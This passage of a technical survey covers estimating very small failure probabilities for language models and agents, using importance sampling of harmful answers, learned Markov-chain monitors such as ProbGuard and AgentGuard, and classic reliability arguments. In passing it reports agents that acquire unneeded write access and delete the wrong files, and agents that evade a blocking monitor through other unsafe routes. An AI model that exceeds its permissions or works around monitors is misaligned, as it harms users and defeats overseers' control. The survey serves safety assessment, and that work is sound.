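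The estimates generally agreed with those from plain sampling and needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. For example, 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities around 10⁻⁴, although 500 plain samples would contain any harmful answers only about 5% of the time.

The reference values are imprecise for probabilities around 10⁻⁴, because they come from 10,000 ordinary answers per request, which would contain only one harmful answer on average. If exactly one answer is harmful, the 95% Clopper-Pearson interval runs from 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ to 5.6 × 10⁻⁴. Angell and colleagues left out requests with no harmful answers in the reference sample when they compared the two methods. Some of their estimates, including one of 5.0 × 10⁻¹², are far too small for 10,000 samples to confirm.

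The definition of the event is another source of error. A separate language model judges the answers, and an answer counts as harmful if it scores at least 0.75 out of 1. If the judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, an estimated probability of 10⁻⁴ could be due entirely to its mistakes.

The wording of a request made a large difference. Angell and colleagues had another model rephrase each request in 25 ways without trying to get around the refusals. For the request with the estimate of 5.0 × 10⁻¹², one rephrasing had an estimate of 1.5 × 10⁻³. The highest of 25 noisy estimates is likely to be too high, but ordinary sampling confirmed the effect. On a subset of 100 requests, the share for which Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer within 100 attempts rose from 11% with the original wording to 61% with the worst rephrasing. A very small p(c) for one prompt is therefore poor evidence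 that p(c) is small for another prompt with the same meaning.

### Rewriting texts step by step

In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) study TinyStories-8M, a model with eight million parameters that writes children's stories. They fix one story opening and estimate the distribution of two scores over continuations of 100 tokens. The scores are the continuation's log-probability and a readability index based on word and sentence length, so one event of interest is a children's story that is very hard to read.

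Their method, a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo, starts with an ordinary story. At each step it cuts the story at a random point, lets the model write a new ending, and accepts the new version with probability

min(1, e^(θ · (new score − old score))).

A positive θ favours high scores. In the long run, this is equivalent to exponentially tilting the distribution of whole texts. Dorman and colleagues run the procedure with several positive and negative values of θ and combine the results to recover the original distribution. The weights depend only on the scores, which avoids the errors that can come from multiplying token ratios. The method also needs access only to the texts the model writes.

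Dorman and colleagues compared the results with 4.2 million ordinary stories. The new method covered much rarer scores with about the same number of generated tokens, but no independent reference exists for those scores. When they doubled the length of the simulation, some of the estimates in the tails changed by almost their full value. They conclude that these estimates probably have the right order of magnitude.

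Reading the rare texts also showed that many of the stories with extreme readability scores weren't sophisticated. In one, the model repeated the syllable "ru" dozens of times, which the index counted as a very long word.

### Events with well-known probabilities

The most thorough test so far is in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, which covers 319 events on GPT-2 Small, with about 120 million parameters, and a version of Gemma-2 with about 2.6 billion. Most of the events are simply that a certain token appears somewhere in the output. The researchers chose them because their probabilities can be calculated accurately without waiting for the token to appear. For each ordinary output, they add up the probability that the token comes next at every position, as long as it hasn't appeared yet:

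Σ (over positions) P(token comes next | text so far).

The average of this sum over many outputs is an unbiased estimate of the event's probability. With about a million outputs, the estimate had a relative standard error of 0.74% for an event with probability 4.0 × 10⁻⁹, even though the token almost certainly never appeared in them.

This works because the token can appear after ordinary text, much as the fault on the ladder can occur at the start of any run. It would help much less with the climb to level 8, because the equivalent calculation adds 0.1 for each visit to level 7, and only one run in 600,000 reaches level 7.

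Iterative Unalignment trains a copy of the model to serve as the proposal. The training rewards a measurable quantity related to the event, such as the probability of the target token, and penalises changes to the model's other token probabilities. The reward must cover every important way the event can happen, or the proposal may sample part of the event too rarely. A reward that is too broad wastes some samples on outputs that don't count as the event.

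The researchers judge each estimate by how many orders of magnitude it is from the true value. They avoid the mean squared relative error because it hardly penalises estimates that are far too low. Judged by the mean squared relative error, their method appeared to improve most on an event for which its estimates were among the worst.

For 60 GPT-2 events with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁷, the 95th-percentile error averaged 1.2 orders of magnitude with 128 samples per estimate, so 95% of the estimates for a typical event were within a factor of about 15 of the true value. For events with probabilities between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷, the method was more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, with training included. For ten-token outputs, the method took about four minutes on one graphics processor to get within a factor of ten, while plain sampling would have taken almost five days.

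The gains were much smaller for events that require three tokens: at most 35-fold when the tokens had to appear in a given order and 11-fold when any order counted. This is partly because these events were more common, with probabilities above 10⁻⁶, and plain sampling works better for more common events. For the most common ones, plain sampling was the more efficient method.

The researchers also tried Dorman and colleagues' method on five single-token events, with 38% more computing time than their own method received.

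| True probability | Iterative Unalignment | Markov chain Monte Carlo |
|---|---|---|
| 6.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 6.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 6.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 7.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 7.4 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 0 |
| 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 9.4 × 10⁻⁸ | 0 |
| 1.4 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁸ | 0 |

The researchers used the same values of θ for every event, and Dorman and colleagues designed the method for gradual scores, so better tuning might narrow the gap. Still, a simulation can pass the usual convergence checks without ever producing the event, so passing them is weak evidence that an estimate of zero is accurate.

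### From short outputs to agents

The outputs in these tests were at most 50 tokens, or two or three sentences. An agent working on a task may write thousands of tokens, and importance weights are much harder to control at that length because each token multiplies the weight by another ratio.

Suppose the ratio at each token varies by about 10% around its mean, independently of the others. After L tokens, the relative variance of the weight is 1.01^L − 1. The table shows how many runs are needed for a relative standard error of 10%, even if every run under the proposal fails.

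| Tokens written | Runs needed |
|---|---|
| 10 | 10 |
| 50 | 64 |
| 100 | 170 |
| 1,000 | 2.1 million |
| 10,000 | 1.6 × 10⁴⁵ |

The problem isn't inevitable, since all failing runs on the swapped ladder have the same weight, whatever their length. Iterative Unalignment reports that GPT-2 events with probabilities between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷ needed 349 samples at ten tokens, 255 at 30 and 1,103 at 50, so the training kept the weights from varying too widely over that range. But the table shows why good results at 50 tokens are weak evidence about results at 1,000.

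In an agent's transcript, only the tokens that the agent writes, including any reasoning before its answer, add to the variation in the weight. The user's instructions and the results of tool calls cancel out. A proposal could also change the model's behaviour only at a few important decisions, much as Angell and colleagues return to the original model partway through an answer. This seems promising for agents, but it requires knowing which decisions matter. Angell and colleagues give formulas for reasoning models and for conversations with several turns but didn't test either.

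Splitting avoids the product of ratios, but early results on text are discouraging. Iterative Unalignment tested a related method that repeatedly copies the most promising unfinished texts. On ten single-token events, it was slightly less efficient than plain sampling because the copies soon descended from only a few openings. Those events may be a poor test, since a rare token can appear without any intermediate progress. An agent that must first obtain a permission and then misuse it passes through stages that splitting could use.

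The studies show that probabilities as low as 10⁻⁹ can be measured for simple events in short outputs from small models, but they don't yet show this for an agent over a long task. Failures that take several steps are harder to make frequent, and the calculation that gave accurate reference values for single tokens loses much of its advantage.

### Extrapolating to deployment

Even a perfect estimate of p(c) for every test prompt would leave out prompts that appear only after release. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) addresses this by estimating the probability of the unwanted behaviour for each test prompt, then extrapolating from the largest of these probabilities to forecast the highest probability among a much larger number of prompts. The extrapolation uses extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima. The paper applies the method to Claude models.

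If F(τ) is the share of prompts whose failure probability is at most τ, the probability that at least one of n independent prompts exceeds τ is

1 − F(τ)ⁿ.

Suppose one prompt in 10,000 has a failure probability above 1%. A test with 2,000 prompts has an 82% chance of containing no such prompt, but a million prompts in deployment would include about 100. The forecast therefore depends on a part of F that the test may not sample, and the analyst has to assume that the tail continues in the same way.

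The estimated failure probability of the riskiest prompt in deployment is very sensitive to how steeply prompts become rarer as their risk rises. Suppose the riskiest of 1,000 test prompts has a failure probability of one in a million, and users will send a billion prompts. If prompts with ten times the risk are ten times rarer, the model will fail almost every time on the riskiest prompt in deployment. If they are 100 times rarer, it will fail on that prompt about once in 1,000 answers. An analyst has to use the few riskiest test prompts to tell these cases apart, and an estimate of the slope from the top ten has a relative standard error of about 30%.

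Extrapolation also assumes that test prompts and real prompts come from the same distribution. A kind of request absent from the test set has no effect on the forecast, just as the ladder's hidden fault has no effect on an estimate from runs in which it never occurs. Jones and colleagues also often needed an easily computed substitute for each prompt's risk. As Angell and colleagues explain, this substitute was the probability that the model produces one specific, hand-written harmful answer, which may not track the total probability of all harmful answers.

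Angell and colleagues replaced this substitute with their own estimates and tested the forecasts on 7,725 rephrased requests. They used 30% of the requests to predict the highest risk among the other 70%, and the predictions were accurate. This was a fairly easy test, because both groups came from the same set of rephrasings and the second was only 2.3 times as large as the first. Their calculation also takes F directly from the observed risks, so it assigns zero probability to any risk above the highest observed.

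## Checking a model learned from an agent's runs

Because nobody can write down a language-model agent's transition probabilities in advance, an analyst can estimate them from recorded runs and then compute the failure probability on the resulting chain. This combines simulation with model checking, and lets the analyst find failures that no recorded run contains by joining transitions from different runs.

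Suppose an agent acquires write access it doesn't need in one test run out of 100. In a second set of tests, the agent has write access from the start and deletes the wrong files in one run out of 1,000. A chain built from both sets gives a probability of one in 100,000 that the agent acquires access and then deletes the wrong files, even if no run contains both steps. The calculation assumes that an agent that acquired write access during a run behaves like one that had it from the start.

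### Intervals on every transition

The analyst first groups similar situations into abstract states, then counts how often the runs move from each state to each other state and puts a confidence interval on every transition probability. A model checker then computes the lowest and highest failure probabilities that these intervals allow.

For 95% confidence across all 100 transitions, each interval may be wrong with a probability of only 0.05%, because all the intervals have to hold at once.

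Researchers call a result probably approximately correct, or PAC, if

P( |p̂ − p| ≤ ε ) ≥ 1 − δ,

where p is the true failure probability, p̂ is the one computed from the learned chain, ε is the permitted error and δ is the permitted probability of a larger error. "Approximately" refers to ε and "probably" to δ.

Earlier tools mostly used Hoeffding's inequality to get a confidence interval for each transition probability. Meggendorfer and colleagues replaced it with the Clopper-Pearson or corrected Wilson interval, which reduced the number of samples needed by a factor of about 1.3 on average. They gained much more by leaving out transitions that don't affect the answer. For example, if runs pass through a group of states with only a few exits, it can be enough to estimate how often they leave by each exit. On nine benchmark problems, the combined changes matched the old method's precision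 with 2 to 134 times fewer samples.

That precision ranged from 0.04 to 0.91 for a probability between 0 and 1, so none of these results could support a claim about rare failures.

### The ladder from 3,500 steps

Suppose an analyst knows that the ladder's probability of moving up, u, is the same at every level from 1 to 7, but doesn't know its value. The analyst records 3,500 steps, of which 350 go up. The 95% interval for u is then about 0.10 ± 0.01. With r = (1 − u)/u, the formula from the model-checking section, (r − 1)/(r⁸ − 1), turns this into a range for the failure probability:

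| Probability of moving up | r | Failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 10.1 | 8.3 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 0.10 | 9 | 1.86 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 0.11 | 8.1 | 3.9 × 10⁻⁷ |

The 3,500 steps come from about 2,800 runs. The chance that at least one of these runs fails is about one in 1,900, and most sets of 2,800 runs never get above level 4. Without the model, 2,800 runs with no failures would give an upper bound of about 0.001 on the probability that a run fails. Ordinary simulation would need 7.8 million runs without a failure to lower that bound to 3.9 × 10⁻⁷.

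The reduction in runs is just as large for a more precise estimate. Reaching a relative standard error of 10% takes about 42,000 runs with the model and 540 million without it.

A small error in u causes a much larger error in the failure probability, because a failing run needs many steps up. Near u = 0.1, a 1% error in u changes the failure probability by about 7.6%. The effect grows as failures become rarer. If the unsafe state is at level 20, the same 3,500 steps give a range for the failure probability from 7.3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 4.9 × 10⁻¹⁸. The upper end is 67 times the lower end, compared with less than five times on the ordinary ladder.

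### If the levels are not alike

The saving comes from assuming that all the levels are alike. The analyst can then use the many steps from level 1 to estimate what happens at level 7, which hardly any run reaches.

Without this assumption, the analyst has to estimate each level separately. On average, 2,800 runs visit level 1 about 3,100 times, level 2 about 350 times, level 3 about 38 times and level 4 about four times. They usually don't reach levels 5 to 7, so the intervals there run from 0 to 1. In the worst case, every run that reaches level 5 fails. This and the wide intervals for levels 3 and 4 give an upper bound of about 0.005, which is worse than the 0.001 from counting failures.

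Learning a chain doesn't improve the point estimate either. Complete runs from level 1 leave each middle level as often as they enter it. A chain learned from these counts therefore reproduces the average number of visits to each level. Its failure probability is exactly the share of runs that failed, which is zero if none did.

So piecing failures together requires either states that share their probabilities, as in the first calculation, or runs that start in different states, as in the write-access example. If the simulator can start at any level, 3,500 steps from each of the seven levels put the probability of failure between about 6 × 10⁻⁸ and 5 × 10⁻⁷, without assuming that the levels are alike. If every run starts at level 1, collecting 3,500 steps at level 7 would take about 1.9 billion runs.

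The assumption can also be wrong without the data showing it. Suppose repairs become harder when many faults have accumulated, so the probability of moving up is 0.5 from level 5 onwards. The failure probability is then 3.7 × 10⁻⁵. About two-thirds of sets of 2,800 runs never reach level 5, and from those the analyst still reports an upper limit of around 3.9 × 10⁻⁷, almost 100 times too low.

### Learned models of language-model agents

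For an agent, someone has to define the levels. *SafetyDrift* (2026) uses five levels of risk, from safe to violated, and estimates the transitions between them from 2,375 steps in 285 recorded runs. Agents at the safe level stayed there with probability 54% and moved to mild risk with probability 32%. Agents at mild risk went straight to a violation with probability 13%. An analyst who assumed that risk rises one level at a time, as on the ladder, would have missed this direct route.

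In *AgentGuard*, Koohestani (2025) proposes learning the model while the agent runs. Developers define the states and actions in a configuration file and add a function call that logs each transition. A background program updates an MDP from the observed frequencies, and Storm periodically checks it. If a probability crosses a threshold, the program can alert a person or trigger an automatic response.

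Koohestani applied this to RepairAgent, an agent that fixes software bugs with 14 tools. Its states include "Collect information" and "Try to fix the bug". After forming a hypothesis, the agent searched the code 75% of the time and looked for similar function calls the other 25%. AgentGuard uses such frequencies directly, without confidence intervals, so early in a deployment it could give a failure probability of zero just because no failure has occurred yet. Koohestani acknowledges that this kind of monitoring can't prove anything about paths that haven't occurred.

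*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) learns the chain before deployment. It describes each situation by yes-or-no conditions taken from the safety rule. For the rule that a household robot must not leave the kitchen for too long while the stove is on, the conditions are whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen, and whether the time limit has passed. In the paper's example, the robot turned on the stove in 31 of 184 observed steps from one state, a probability of 16.85%, with a 95% interval of about 12% to 23%.

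During a task, ProbGuard looks up the probability that the agent will stay safe, given its current state. If this probability falls below a threshold, it either stops the agent or adds a warning to the agent's prompt. Wang and colleagues tested ProbGuard on simulated household tasks with an agent based on GPT-4o-mini.

| Response | Threshold | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | – | 40.6% | 59.4% |
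| Stop the agent | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop the agent | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn the agent | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

They also tested it on a driving simulator. With a threshold of 0.3, it warned of a violation up to 15.8 seconds ahead and raised no false alarms. With a threshold of 0.7, it warned up to 38.7 seconds ahead but also raised an alarm on every safe run.

These results show that a rough model can help in deciding when to intervene. They don't give the failure probability of the monitored agent, because a warning changes the agent's behaviour and Wang and colleagues learned the chain from runs without warnings. The difference can be large. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, describes one in which a monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and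 correctly, because they found other unsafe routes.

### What an error of 0.1 allows

Wang and colleagues calculated that a PAC guarantee with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05 would require 185 to 1,016 runs for the driving scenarios and 530 to 100,000 for the household tasks. They used 30 runs per scenario, and say they wanted to test whether the warnings were useful rather than certify the models.

Even with enough runs, an error of 0.1 is about 540,000 times the ladder's failure probability. A computed probability of zero would be compatible with a failure in one run out of ten. An error that large may be acceptable for a monitor with a threshold of 0.5, but it is too large to support a claim about catastrophes. Thirty ordinary runs without a failure give an upper bound of 9.5% without a model.

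For transitions that aren't rare, the number of samples needed grows in proportion to 1/ε², so lowering ε from 0.1 to 10⁻⁷ takes a trillion times as many.

Small errors in the transition probabilities can also produce large errors in the result. The one-state system from the model-checking section fails with probability 5 × 10⁻⁷ at each step and 0.5 overall. If a learned model had the correct per-step probability of ending safely but put the per-step probability of failure at 2.5 × 10⁻⁷, the computed overall probability of failure would be one third.

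Wang and colleagues' stronger guarantee covers many properties at once, and the number of samples it requires grows with the square of a "conditioning number" that measures this effect. The conditioning number was between 1 and 481 for the household tasks but between 10⁷ and 10⁸ for driving, where the car stays in the same abstract state for more than 99.9% of steps. For driving, they therefore used a weaker guarantee that covers only the property being checked.

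There is also some doubt about the guarantee itself, because Wang and colleagues' formula for the number of samples uses the Chen bound. Meggendorfer and colleagues write that it is unclear how this bound follows from the earlier literature and whether it is correct.

### Transitions that never occurred

Some transitions are possible but absent from the data, and estimating probabilities from observed frequencies gives these transitions a probability of zero in the learned chain. Wang and colleagues avoid this in the household tasks by using Laplace smoothing, which adds one to the count of every transition that the rules of the environment allow.

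The ladder's hidden fault, which sends one run in a million straight to level 8, shows the problem with both. The fault almost certainly won't appear in 2,800 runs, so its observed frequency will be zero. Smoothing raises the estimate to 1/2,802, which is about 360 times too high and depends only on the number of runs. If the analyst hadn't thought of the fault, they wouldn't have included the transition, and smoothing would leave its probability at zero.

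A confidence interval accounts for the fault correctly if the model includes the fault as a possible outcome. After 2,800 starts without a fault, the upper limit on its probability is about 0.001, the same limit that counting failures gives. Lowering that limit to one in a million takes three million starts without a fault, so the learned model no longer needs less data than counting failures does.

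Meggendorfer and colleagues also consider the case where the analyst doesn't know which transitions exist. The analyst must then know a minimum probability for any transition. For example, if every transition has a probability of at least 1%, and the lower limits for the observed ones add up to more than 99%, no other transition can exist. But assuming a 1% minimum excludes any fault with a one-in-a-million probability.

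### Agents whose past matters

An agent's next step can depend on anything in its transcript, whereas the next step in a Markov chain depends only on the current state. An abstract state made up of a few yes-or-no conditions omits most of the transcript.

Even a weak dependence on the past can greatly change the failure probability. Suppose the ladder moves up with probability 0.2 if its last step was up, and with probability 0.089 otherwise. Overall, 10% of steps still go up, so an analyst who only counts upward steps gets the same interval as before. But the failure probability is now 9.7 × 10⁻⁶, 52 times as high as on the original ladder and 25 times the upper limit from 3,500 steps. More data would narrow the interval, but it would still be centered near the wrong value.

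An analyst can test for this. Of the roughly 350 steps that follow a step up, about 70 would go up again instead of the expected 35, far more than chance would explain. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) presents a tool called TraceToChain that includes such a test. The tool groups similar steps of an agent's runs into states, then compares a model in which the next step depends only on the current state with one in which it also depends on the previous state. The second model always fits at least as well, so the test subtracts a penalty for its extra parameters.

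Another test compares how many steps runs take to succeed in the data and in the learned chain. On seven controlled sets of runs, the researchers fitted the chain to half of the runs and used it to predict the share of the other half that would have succeeded by each step. The largest error was 0.053. They have not yet tested recordings from widely used agent benchmarks.

Such tests can reject a model, but passing them is weak evidence about rare failures. They can't detect unusual behaviour in states the runs never reached, and a test that looks two states back might not reveal that an agent acts differently because of a document it read 50 steps earlier. Wang and colleagues warn that their guarantee covers the error from having too few runs, but not from a poor choice of states.

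### Bounds without assuming independence

The worst-case bound from *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* holds however the errors of an agent's components are correlated. The paper applies it to the actions an agent has taken so far and the one it is about to take.

In the paper's example, an agent removes sensitive data from file A, merges the result with file B, and sends the merged file to an outside company. File A contains sensitive data with probability 0.9 and file B with probability 0.2. The redaction tool fails with probability 0.1. If these events were independent, the merged file would contain sensitive data with probability

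0.9 × 0.1 + 0.2 − (0.9 × 0.1 × 0.2) = 0.272.

Without independence, two general rules apply:

P(X and Y) ≤ min( P(X), P(Y) ) and P(X or Y) ≤ P(X) + P(Y).

The first rule covers the case where the tool fails only on files that contain sensitive data, which gives a probability of up to 0.1 for a leak from file A. The second covers the case where the two files are never both sensitive, which gives 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3. A monitor that blocks actions with a leak probability of 0.3 or more would therefore stop the agent, but one that assumed independence would let it continue.

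The difference is much larger when an agent repeats a safeguard. If the redaction tool fails with probability p and the agent runs it twice on the same file, the probability that both runs fail can be as high as p, because a tool that misses a phone number the first time will probably miss it again. Assuming the runs are independent would give p².

An exact calculation has to consider every combination of true and false facts, and 30 facts have more than a billion combinations. The paper's method therefore tracks only the probability of each fact and each pair of facts, which makes it fast enough to use while the agent is running. The resulting bound may be higher than necessary but is never too low. If the analyst knows that two errors are independent, positively correlated or negatively correlated, the calculation can include that.

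For very small probabilities, however, the bound becomes much looser without the independence assumption. Suppose three safeguards each fail once in 1,000 uses and a catastrophe requires all three to fail. If the failures are independent, the probability that all three fail is one in a billion. If we know nothing about their correlation, the best upper bound is one in 1,000. Similarly, if we knew only that each of seven steps on the ladder goes up with probability 0.1, the probability that all seven go up could be anywhere from 0 to 0.1, instead of the 10⁻⁷ implied by independence.

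The bound also depends on the failure rates of the individual tools. The paper recommends measuring these on a representative set of test cases and using the upper Clopper-Pearson limit. It assumes that an attacker can't make the tools fail more often than they did in testing.

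## How far a very small bound can be believed

A bound on the ladder's failure probability is a bound for a real machine only if the machine behaves like the ladder. How closely they must agree depends on the length of a run. Suppose that, in every state, the model's probability for any set of next states is within δ of the real one. We can then simulate the model and the real system side by side so that they separate with probability at most δ at each step. Over T steps,

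real failure probability ≤ model's failure probability + T · δ.

For a task of 1,000 steps, δ must be below 10⁻¹² to keep the second term below 10⁻⁹. Experiments on a real system are unlikely to establish that δ is so small, so a very small bound needs other support.

### What testing can establish

Safety engineers studied this problem in the 1990s with aircraft in mind. A common requirement for civil airliners was fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour, and one processor for urban trains had a limit of 10⁻¹². In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) defend the airliner figure as reasonable, because at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. But they argue that nobody can show that complex software meets the requirement.

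In the same year, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long a test would take. A system that fails with probability 10⁻⁹ on a ten-hour mission runs for about 10¹⁰ hours between failures. Waiting for a single failure would take 1.14 million years with one copy of the system and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

Fixing bugs during testing doesn't help enough. Butler and Finelli fitted a trend to six programs whose failure rates had dropped with each repair, and assumed that the trend would continue indefinitely. Under that assumption, finding just the last bug that had to be removed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program. The bugs that remain after long testing are those that rarely cause errors. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on large systems in which about a third of the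 faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and the only way to gain confidence that it hasn't is another long period without failures.

There is an exception. The expected test time is

R · K · t / P,

where R is the time one test takes, K is how often the system receives an input, t is the length of the mission and P is the permitted failure probability. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the million years shrink to 16 months. Butler and Finelli set this case aside because real-time controllers receive many inputs per second. A fast simulator uses the same loophole, which is why 16 million runs of the ladder take only 16 seconds. But those are runs of a model, and the time saved does nothing to show that the model is right.

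The same problem affects self-driving cars. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, found that demonstrating that such cars are reliable would take hundreds of millions of miles of driving, and sometimes hundreds of billions. A rough calculation gives similar figures. Human drivers in the United States cause about one death per 100 million miles. By the zero-failure formula, showing that a self-driving car is no worse takes 300 million miles without a death, or about 14 years for 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Estimating the death rate with a relative standard error of 10% requires observing about 100 deaths, which at the human rate would take 10 billion miles, or about 460 years for the same 100 cars.

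### An even chance of doing as well again

A clean record is also weaker evidence about the future than it seems. Suppose an analyst knows nothing about the failure probability p and treats every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Before testing, the probability that n independent runs will all be clean is

∫ (from 0 to 1) (1 − p)ⁿ dp = 1/(n + 1).

The probability that n + m runs will all be clean is 1/(n + m + 1). Dividing this by the probability for n runs gives the chance that, after n clean runs, the next m will be clean too:

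(n + 1)/(n + m + 1).

For m = n this is (n + 1)/(2n + 1), just over one half. After a million clean runs of the ladder, this analyst gives about a 50% chance that the next million runs are all clean and a 9% chance that the next ten million are. The true chances are 83% and 16%.

A uniform prior is very pessimistic, since it gives only a one-in-a-million chance beforehand that p is below one in a million. Littlewood and Strigini therefore let the analyst start with a more favourable belief, described by two numbers a and b. After a time t₀ without failure, the chance of lasting a further time t is

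( (b + t₀)/(b + t₀ + t) )ᵃ.

With a = 1, a system that has run for t₀ hours without failure has an even chance of lasting another b + t₀ hours. An analyst who wants that further period to be a million hours, but can test for only 1,000, needs b = 999,000. The analyst must therefore have believed, before any testing, that the system had an even chance of lasting 999,000 hours.

Littlewood and Strigini consider the other possible sources of such a belief. If a development method has produced n successful systems out of n, the formula above with m = 1 gives the next one an (n + 1)/(n + 2) chance of success, which is only 92% after ten successes. Having separate teams write the same program doesn't make failures independent, because some inputs are hard for everyone. Suppose each of two versions fails on 10% of the hardest 1% of inputs and on no others, so each fails once in 1,000 inputs. On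 a hard input, both fail with probability 1%, so overall they fail together once in 10,000 inputs, rather than the once in a million expected if their failures were independent.

Proofs do better, but they apply only to a formal description of the system and its surroundings. If a proof is wrong, it gives no indication of how often the system fails.

### The chance that the analysis is flawed

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, put this last point into a formula. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the analysis is sound. A report that gives a probability of one in a billion has estimated P(X | A), whereas the reader wants

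P(X) = P(X | A) · P(A) + P(X | not A) · P(not A).

Suppose a model checker returns 10⁻⁹ for a policy, there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the analysis has a serious flaw, and the policy fails with probability 10⁻⁴ if it does. Then

P(X) ≈ 10⁻⁹ + 10⁻³ · 10⁻⁴ ≈ 10⁻⁷,

about 100 times the computed value, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

With the same assumptions about flaws, the ladder's failure probability rises from 1.86 × 10⁻⁷ to about 2.9 × 10⁻⁷, and that of the ladder with its unsafe state at level 20 rises from 6.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ to 10⁻⁷. The extra 12 levels make the computed probability 280 billion times smaller but the overall probability only about three times smaller. Beyond a certain point, checking the analysis lowers the overall probability estimate more than adding levels does.

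A one-in-a-thousand chance that an argument is flawed is not an especially pessimistic assumption. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. They also discuss a safety analysis for a particle collider that put the risk of destroying the Earth below 2 × 10⁻⁹ per year. The argument had around 30 steps, so even a one-in-10,000 chance of a mistake at each step would give the whole argument a 0.3% chance of being wrong.

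The safety argument for the collider contained a flaw that nobody noticed until the collider had been running for five years. The argument relied on the fact that the Earth and other bodies had survived natural collisions of the same kind, but if the Earth hadn't survived, nobody would be around to notice. The corrected analysis gave an even lower risk, below 10⁻¹² per year. The flaw meant that the original number was not a good reason for confidence, even though it didn't mean that the collider was dangerous.

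Ord and colleagues divide possible flaws into those of theory, model and calculation. The certificates and verified solvers described earlier make calculation errors much less likely, but they don't prevent a model from leaving something out. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test, for example, neglected the reactions of one form of lithium, and the explosion was 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8.

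If an unknown flaw has made a computed probability of 10⁻⁹ wrong, the true probability is probably higher, because almost any alternative is higher. If the computed probability were 0.5, the true one could just as well be lower. The formula's weakness is that it requires P(X | not A), which Ord and colleagues admit is extremely hard to estimate. In the example above, the answer of 10⁻⁷ depends directly on the assumed 10⁻⁴, and the formula provides no way to obtain that number.

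### Conservative Bayesian inference

Sceptics and their critics agree that strong claims need evidence from before the test, but disagree about whether anyone can use that evidence honestly. A full prior distribution specifies far more detail than an assessor knows, and details chosen for convenience can determine the result. Conservative Bayesian inference, which *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) applies to self-driving cars, requires the assessor to state only one or two prior beliefs. It then uses the prior consistent with those beliefs that gives the least favourable conclusion.

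One theorem of this kind works as follows. Before testing, the assessor has confidence θ that the failure probability p is at most ε, the goal of the design. The claim to be supported is weaker, that p is at most L, where L is larger than ε. After n independent miles or runs without failure, the assessor's confidence in this claim is at least

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [ θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − L)ⁿ ].

The least favourable prior puts probability on only two values. It places all of the confidence θ at ε, because any lower value would make a clean record more likely and so strengthen the claim. It places the rest just above L, where a clean record is as likely as it can be if the claim is false.

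For a car, let L be one death per 100 million miles, and let the design goal be a tenth of that rate. The table shows how many miles the car must drive without a death to meet the theorem's requirement.

| Confidence in the design goal before driving | Miles for 95% confidence in the claim | Miles for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 571 million | 755 million |
| 50% | 327 million | 511 million |
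| 90% | 83 million | 266 million |
| 95% | 0 | 183 million |

If an assessor is already 90% confident in the design, the driving needed falls to 83 million miles, which cuts the time for the fleet of 100 cars from 14 years to about four. This reduction comes from the assessor's prior confidence. At 95% prior confidence, shown in the bottom row, the claim needs no driving at all, so the result is only as reliable as the evidence for that 95%.

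The theorem doesn't make extreme claims practical to support either. If L and ε are both 1,000 times smaller, every entry in the table is 1,000 times larger. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019), an earlier paper on the same approach, accepts that operational testing alone can't establish ultra-high reliability and that other evidence would have to justify very strong prior beliefs. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a 2025 mailing-list discussion, a researcher who had revisited Kalra and Paddock's calculation defends the Bayesian version as more realistic, since nobody would develop a car without taking precautions that justify some confidence before it drives. But the researcher also says that strong claims remain hard to prove.

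### Adding real runs to a proof

The same reasoning can supply the number that Ord and colleagues' formula lacks. Let φ be the probability that a proof or model-checking result is flawed, and suppose that in this case the system fails with an unknown probability q per run. The analyst then observes n runs of the real system, all clean. The probability that the result is flawed and the next run fails is now about

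φ · q · (1 − q)ⁿ.

If q is large, the clean record would have been very unlikely, and if q is tiny, the next run is unlikely to fail. The worst case is in between, at about q = 1/n, where the expression equals φ/(2.718 · n).

With φ = 1/1,000, it takes about 368,000 clean runs to bring this down to 10⁻⁹. Without a proof, it would take three billion clean runs to support the same figure at 95% confidence. The proof and the test complement each other, because the proof makes a high failure probability unlikely and the test would probably have exposed one.

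This is the most encouraging result for claiming a very small probability, but it has two conditions. The 368,000 runs must be of the real system under real conditions, since simulated runs may share the model's flaw, and someone has to justify the value of φ. The 10⁻⁹ figure is also only the risk on the next run. Over the next 368,000 runs, the probability of a failure caused by a flaw can be as high as φ/4, or one in 4,000.

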